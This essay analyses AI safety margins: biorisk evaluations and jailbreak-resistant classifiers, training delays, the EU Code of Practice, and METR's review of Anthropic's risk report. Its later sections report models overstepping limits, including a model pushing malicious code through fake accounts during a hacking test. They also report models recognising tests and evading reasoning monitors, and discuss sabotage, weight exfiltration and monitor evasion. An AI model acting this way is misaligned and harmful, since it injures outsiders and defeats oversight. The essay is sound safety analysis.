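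If we treat 2.8 as the strength and the measured ratio as the load, Opus 4 had a safety factor of 1.1. How far we can trust that margin depends on the sampling error. We assume that each group had nine people and that the error in the ratio is lognormal. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among individual plans, the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is about 30% for Opus 4 and 0.7% for Sonnet 4. If they are the standard error of each average, the chances are about 43% and 20%. A trial of this size could not rule out a ratio above 2.8 for Opus 4 on either reading, or for Sonnet 4 on the second.

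The ratio also cannot exceed 4 when the control group scores 25%, because a perfect score is 100%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that a fivefold improvement would need a score of 125%, and quotes a reply that Anthropic knows about this oddity and measures the effect in several ways.

Those other measurements, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, did not agree with each other:

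| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Comparison | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Sonnet 4: 0.55 | More concern |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | Sonnet 4: 0.64 | More concern |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 questions | Threshold: 27 of 33 | Well below the threshold, but the grading was unreliable |
| Multiple-choice virology | Above the experts' average of 22% | Sonnet 3.7 was also above it | Too easy to be informative |
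| Creative biology | 0.45 | Sonnet 3.7: 0.41 | Weak evidence against a large improvement |

Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the model had helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models had (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had got from its tests to its decision to activate ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required evidence that the model was safely below the threshold, and mixed results cannot provide that, though they would also be poor evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might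 remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

### What the protections did and what they cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, then had a model generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

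Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. For example, two people had to approve access, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. The controls were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. TIME reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attackers working for a government.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some idea of how many more harmless requests are refused when a safeguard is tightened. Engineers retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But on a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of harmless questions blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most users seldom ask such questions, so refusals in everyday use would be much rarer, but biologists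 might notice the difference. Anthropic thought it could reverse much of the increase by adding harmless biology to the training examples.

Anthropic described the extra computing only as "moderate". It limited the burden of the safeguards partly by using smaller classifiers than the ones it had tested most heavily, and by aiming for fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that the released system might be easier to break as a result. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, but Anthropic's staff had to vet each applicant by hand, and an attacker might pose as an exempt customer or steal its access key.

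In a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people had got past the heavier classifiers on the first question, but only four of them got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic expected an effective and publicly known universal jailbreak to be available for the released system on no more than 10% to 20% of days.

That would be a poor record for a pressure vessel's safety valve. Anthropic considered it acceptable because it thought an attacker would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and having a working jailbreak on only three days a month would make that much harder. The safeguards would give little protection if one day's help were enough, since the attacker could wait for a day when the jailbreak worked. Anthropic thought this less likely but was not confident.

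The company set no numerical target for these protections because it believed nobody could yet estimate the risk from solid statistics. Its standard was that attackers should face significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. It rejected stricter interpretations partly because it thought their drawbacks would be out of proportion to their benefits.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

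ChatGPT agent can browse the web, use a computer terminal and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 as its first product with a "High" rating for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI gives this rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution.

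The agent's test results don't explain the timing. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that the agent scored about the same on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without a High rating. The agent's access to the web and a terminal may have worried OpenAI more than its scores did, or the company may have become more cautious. With Opus 4, by contrast, higher scores on some of the tests were the main reason for the change.

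The High rating requires stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security. For the first time, OpenAI's claim that a product was safe depended on those safeguards, not on the model lacking dangerous abilities. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, recommended the decision as an example to other developers, along with OpenAI's use of outside testers and continuous monitoring.

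According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company later rated that model's reasoning version High, again without definitive evidence and in almost the same words. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* includes tests of Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, that were meant to rule out the next level up, which is for models that could help experts as well as novices.

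### A margin in time

Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on 30 November 2026. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time, so it moved pretraining, the first long stage of a model's training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would postpone training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

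Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from designing their successors faster than people can check the results.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive as a result. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's median estimate was only two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low.

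The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still test new methods and improve existing models, and can presumably use the idle computers for other work. Only the new pretrained model is delayed. A much simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the model it replaces, going without it for 42 days loses 6% of 42 days' research, or about two and a half days.

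Waiting before using each new AI model has a larger effect because the delay repeats. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
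|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The first two columns are medians of widely spread forecasts. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check because they come from the same forecasting model. The pair explain that even a 60-day wait has fairly little effect because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that a slowdown might give "an extra year or two".

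We can compare the training delay with Anthropic's old sixfold buffer by converting the delay into growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate the company has used as an example, stopping all progress for six weeks would prevent growth by a factor of about 1.3. A delay of two to three days would prevent growth of less than 2%.

These forecasts leave out the reason Anthropic gave for the delay. A safety margin can grow because danger comes later or protections come sooner, and the AI Futures Project estimated only the first. If six weeks of work made the weights much harder to steal, the next model would be safer even if dangerous abilities appeared almost on schedule. Assessing the delay would require knowing how much security and alignment improved by January.

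The delay may also have changed little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a pretence would be so serious that an employee would expose it. Outside evaluators may be able to check, because Anthropic has started giving them roughly the access its employees have.

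### Who should have to prove what

Supporters of wider margins argue that some AI failures would be permanent. Gun founders could learn from burst barrels, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone or left AI systems in control. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, so that nobody builds AI that could threaten humanity's existence until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. If China refused, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

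Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and expects that good choices can make the risks very small. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block models that posed an unacceptable danger. Lifland supports both measures but thinks many years of slowdown would be needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for the claim that careful work can make AI safe.

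Some people would go further and put the whole burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince independent auditors that each model was safe to deploy, and stop development if they failed. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also favours slowing down but opposes this rule. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on loose judgements. With so much pressure to continue, Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. The rule might also take effect too late, when the danger was already close, and it would not stop thieves from stealing a company's methods before it deploys anything.

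Westover prefers fixed limits, such as banning companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or restricting the computing power they use for such research. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory testing period that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could use the model only for safety tests until the period ended.

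Like a fixed safety factor, a fixed limit still works when risk estimates are unreliable, and inspectors can easily check whether a developer has complied. But it treats careful and careless developers alike, and it would give them less reason to improve their tests, because better evidence would not shorten the wait. Regulators could avoid this by setting a minimum wait for everyone and extending it for developers with weak evidence.

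### Rivals, lost benefits and when to stop waiting

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when others do, the careful company should not stop alone.

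That conclusion depends on whether others would follow. Let q be the chance that they would, and suppose a shared slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is the better choice if 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8, which means q must be above about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether one company should stop.

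A law that slowed all American AI companies would keep them from losing ground to one another, but not to China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and would have fewer advances to steal. This is a good reason to think that a short slowdown would shrink the lead by less than the length of the slowdown. It is weaker support for a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary but accepts would probably need an international agreement.

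Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies will restrain themselves when their profits depend on speed, and notes that Amodei's concerns did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock-market flotation. Karpf adds that bank inspectors work only because governments can impose serious penalties, and the outside monitors Anthropic invited have no such power. The training delay is some evidence against Karpf's view, since it may have reduced Anthropic's lead, but nobody could have forced the company to keep to it.

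Slowing down also delays benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people who die waiting for a cure, the harm of a delay is irreversible too. Amodei still favours a slowdown, because he thinks building AI too fast would be reckless and progress would still seem fast. The objection is stronger for longer delays. A 60 to 90-day wait might postpone new treatments by several months, while a pause of many years could lead to far more deaths unless it prevented a catastrophe.

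Precautions can also continue long after anyone can justify them. Westover warns that a rule requiring proof of safety could hold back AI for too long or too briefly. Anthropic said it would end the protections for Opus 4 if it found that the model was below the threshold, but its existing tests could not settle that question. Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits that would end at a milestone, an idea that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support in part in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Developers and governments would first have to agree on what the milestone is and how to test for it. A 14-day wait avoids that difficulty, but it ends on schedule even if the evaluators have learned nothing new about the model.

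## The safety margin required by the EU Code of Practice

Developers who follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and must explain that margin to a regulator. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, so each company chooses its own.

### A voluntary code backed by a binding law

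The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Act describes the duties only in general terms, so the European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to spell them out. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of its safety chapter.

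A company can decline to sign the Code and show that it complies with the Act in another way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the Code carries more weight than a company's own policy. The think tank interface (2025) says the Code is significant because it is connected to binding law, unlike earlier voluntary schemes. The Commission also takes the Code into account when assessing companies that have not signed, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

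Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code. As of January 2026, xAI had signed only the safety chapter and Meta had declined to sign, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

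On 24 August the AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their safety duties. The Office has few people to study the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. The chairs had recommended 100 for the Office's safety unit.

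### From risk tiers to a decision

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover the decision about whether to go ahead with a model. The company has to:

1. Define tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. Describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify this method.
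3. Apply the method to the model, with a safety margin.
4. Continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to withhold or recall the model.

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a tier 2 model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

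The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

| What may be uncertain | The Code's examples |
|---|---|
| The sources of the risk | The model's abilities improve after the assessment |
| The assessment | Under-elicitation; the past accuracy of similar assessments |
| The safeguards | Someone or something circumvents, deactivates or subverts them |

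Cannon had the first of these problems when gunpowder improved and old walls became too thin for it. The Code's example of past accuracy is its closest equivalent to the long records that bridge designers use. If a company's last few models were more capable than its tests had indicated, the company should allow for a similar error in the next one.

### What the company must tell the AI Office

Before a company puts a model on the market, it must write a report on the model's safety and security. Under Measure 7.2, the report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

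The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version that covers the margins. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines the justification.

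The Code requires companies to publish summaries of these reports only "as necessary", so the AI Office may be the only outside body that knows how wide a company's margin is.

### No unit, no minimum and no schedule

An aircraft manufacturer can look up the casting factor that goes with each level of inspection. The Code gives AI developers nothing similar.

The Code does not set a unit for the safety margin. Measure 3.4 allows a company to express a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely", and nobody can calculate the difference between "moderate" and "critical". Because the tiers must be measurable, a company could state its margin as a difference in test scores, but the Code does not require this. Companies also define their thresholds differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy, which uses qualitative thresholds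 because they are more flexible, and xAI's, which uses quantitative ones. Both companies have signed the safety chapter, but a regulator would struggle to tell which kept the wider margin.

The Code also sets no minimum size for the margin. The AI Office could argue that a company's margin was not "appropriate", but it would have no figure to cite.

The third omission is a schedule that links the margin to the quality of the inspection. The Code implies that a company that knows less about its model needs a wider margin, because it has more uncertainty to take into account, but it doesn't specify how much wider. It sets no fixed reduction in the margin for a developer that gives outside auditors full access, or fixed increase for one that tests half-heartedly.

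The drafters may have had little choice but to leave out a number. If the Code had set one, companies might have been no better able to show that they were meeting it than Anthropic was with its sixfold buffer.

### An illustration with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer scores its models for dangerous biological ability. Tier 3 begins at 100 points, and the developer has decided that its present safeguards would be inadequate for a tier 3 model. Its new model scores 82, which puts it in tier 2.

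The company first allows for error in its assessment. Outside testers have usually got about 4 more points out of its earlier models than its own evaluators did, with a standard deviation of 5, so the new model's true score is probably about 86. The company then allows for changes in the source of the risk. It expects better tools and prompts to add 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3, before its next report in six months.

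The expected score is now 92, and the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the model has about a 1 in 12 chance of being above 100 by the next report.

Safeguards are harder to include because they change how much ability the company can tolerate, not what the model can do. Suppose the company would set the limit at 90 if its safeguards did not work, and thinks they have a 10% chance of failing. The model then has about a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding whichever limit applies.

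| Chance of exceeding the limit that the company accepts | Highest acceptable score if the safeguards certainly work | Highest acceptable score if they have a 10% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| 1 in 740 | 72.5 | 67.0 |

The model's score of 82 is acceptable in only one of these six cases. The margin, measured from the tier 3 boundary, ranges from 17.5 to 33 points. It varies only with the accepted chance of failure, which the Code lets the company choose, and with the company's confidence in its safeguards.

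Better testing would reduce the margin. If the company cut the uncertainty about elicitation from 5 points to 2, the highest acceptable score in the 1 in 20 row would rise from 80.4 to 84.1 with reliable safeguards, and the model would pass. A regulator could build a schedule from such calculations, but would need evidence for both uncertainty figures that did not come only from the company's own records. The 10% figure would be even harder to justify, because it depends on what attackers have not yet tried.

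### How companies interpret the duty

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins". As its one example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It did this with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better techniques may later elicit more.

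This interpretation deals with two of the Code's three uncertainties, the assessment and later improvements in ability. It widens the margin when the evidence is weaker, as engineers do. But OpenAI does not say how confident it must be, whether 90% or 99.9%, before it considers a threshold ruled out. The example also describes the company's past practice and does not commit it to repeating that practice. The framework requires safeguards to be sufficient and proportionate to the risk, but it does not give an allowance for the chance that they fail.

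OpenAI's framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires companies to define tiers for this risk. OpenAI may have included such tiers in the version it gives the AI Office, but without them there is no limit from which to measure a margin.

A template framework by METR (2025) is no more specific and repeats the phrase "appropriate safety margins".

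### Should companies choose the size?

The drafters left companies room to find better methods. The Code's introduction describes finding the most effective ways to ensure safety as "an evolving challenge", and the talk *The EU Code of Practice* praises the text for focusing on outcomes. The chairs also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would let it add numbers once someone could justify them. Anthropic welcomed the Code as a baseline for transparency but argued that the rules should stay flexible because AI changes quickly.

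Critics worry more about how a regulator can check such flexible rules. Martino Lena points out that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring particular choices. GovAI found that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

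Requiring companies to disclose their margins seems a more useful first step than setting a minimum, which would be easier to enforce but would be a guess today. If every company had to state the limit, the measured result, the allowance for each uncertainty and the chance of failure it accepts, the AI Office could compare companies even before anyone knew what the right margin was. After a few years, it could also check which allowances had been large enough.

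The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already gives more detailed guidance on another part of the Code. It interprets the rules on who inside a company must manage risk, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. Measure 4.1 would benefit from similar guidance.

Competition may also reduce the margin. Some companies' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a company considers going ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that relied on one would accept more risk without having learned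 anything new about its own model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. METR lists this clause as the nearest counterpart to Measure 4.1, but the clause does not require a margin below the thresholds.

SB 53 may still give some legal force to a voluntary margin, because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI uses the same document for California and the EU, so its promise of "appropriate safety margins" is part of its Californian framework too. The state would find such a vague promise hard to enforce. A definite margin would be easier to enforce, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

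New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither duty sets a margin, though incident reports could eventually show whether the margins companies chose were wide enough.

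## METR's review of Anthropic's 2026 risk report

The EU and California leave AI companies to choose their own margins and explain them. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page explanation of its margins, covering the models it had on 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. In October reviewers at METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm.

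### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is mostly about Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic is concerned that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could misuse that access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The company lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding a weakness in computer code for a later model to exploit, or copying its own weights to an outside computer.

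Anthropic splits misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody stops it.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
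| Unknown and severe, in some situations only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of these ratings depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately defeat the checks it relies on. Finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if a model cannot hide its misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if it can.

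Anthropic gives four reasons to think severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, had not shown it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be broadly misaligned, the bad behaviour was obvious. Anthropic also thinks such misalignment would probably have shown up during training, and its tests of the finished models did not find it. All four would be weak evidence about a model that could conceal its aims.

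The case for stopping harm in time also depends on the models' limits. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once and that some attempts would happen where the company was monitoring. If monitors catch 30% of attempts, they would catch at least one of ten independent attempts 97% of the time, but a model that needed only one attempt would go undetected 70% of the time. Attempts by copies of one model are also unlikely to be independent.

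Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It warns that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Its previous report, in February, rated the risk "very low", and Anthropic thought the evidence in August could still support that rating.

### What METR's reviewers saw

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was low, based more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right to doubt the methods, a rating of "low" is only slightly reassuring,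 since Anthropic might have reached it even if the risk were higher.

The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version cannot check these examples, and might have assumed that the missing parts were at least as reassuring as the rest.

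Even the public version disclosed some lapses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points to an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It concerned misuse, not misalignment, but it shows why a safeguard's test results are not enough, since a filter that does very well in tests may not be running where the company needs it.

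Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they used no evidence beyond Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

Later reviews should have more information to draw on. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

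METR had already used much more confidential data to review another part of the August report, on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

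Risk can be low even when an early warning threshold has been crossed, and the delay in outsiders finding out matters more than the crossing itself. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, Anthropic's example of normal progress, it roughly doubled between 15 July and 5 November. Much of the warning time could therefore have passed before outsiders learned that the threshold might have been crossed.

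### Why the margin shrinks as models improve

If we treat a model like a gun, the load is the harm it could do if it tried, and the strength is how much of that harm the developer's training and safeguards could prevent. METR judged that the load was small. It did not find that the strength was large, and had some reason to think the strength was less than it appeared. James Watt's steam engines were similarly safe because they ran at low pressure.

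A margin of this kind shrinks whenever a model gets better at difficult tasks, even if nothing about the model gets worse. In a hypothetical example, a catastrophic act of sabotage takes ten steps, the model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting it, and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
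| 70% | 3% | 1 in 35,000 |
| 80% | 11% | 1 in 9,300 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 97% | 74% | 1 in 1,400 |

The risk rises 26-fold from the first row to the last, although the model is no more likely to attempt sabotage and the safeguards are just as good. To keep the risk at 1 in 35,000, the developer would need safeguards that missed only about one attempt in 260, instead of one in ten. If the model never failed a step, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 and would depend only on how likely the model was to attempt sabotage and how likely the safeguards were to miss it. In practice, a more capable model would probably also be better at evading safeguards, so the risk would rise faster than the table shows.

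Even the size of the load is uncertain. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on past trends, some information from Anthropic and the mistakes it had seen the model make. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

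Anthropic has every commercial reason to fix these shortcomings. An AI developer is always working to remove the limits that make up this margin, whereas a gun founder who thickened a wall had no reason to thin it again the next year. Anthropic may also be removing these limits faster than before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

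### Tests that a model can recognise

A proof charge works as a test because a gun's iron resists pressure the same way whether or not the gun is being tested. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. In other ways models are easier to test than guns, since a test does not weaken a model and developers can repeat it thousands of times on identical copies.

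In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

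Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The figure applies only to a model with its safeguards off that was told to hack something, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The runs do show that the model would deceive and harm outsiders to complete a narrow task.

One possible excuse is that the model thought nothing in the exercise was real. This seems more plausible for four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems after an evaluation company had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first told Congress that those break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had put the models online. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company later retreated from that letter. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment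 and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models' own motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute describes testing the excuse on Mythos 5. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and the model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm does not seem to explain the attacks either. The replay could not rule out that the model did not believe what it was told about the target.

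Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The attack rate alone cannot settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of the tests it recognises. If it recognises no tests, testers see an attack rate of 20%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises three tests in four, they see 5% and may conclude that it is four times as safe. It would help somewhat to look only at runs in which the model does not mention a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Testers would learn more by making the tests more realistic. If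 the attack rate rose as the model became less suspicious, at least part of the apparent improvement would be an effect of the testing.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November raise the same question. OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. Its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, adds that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence than the same behaviour from an unsuspecting model. This doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse with real users, because a model can notice a test and act as it would have anyway. The UK institute reported in December that frontier models' reasoning is also getting harder to monitor.

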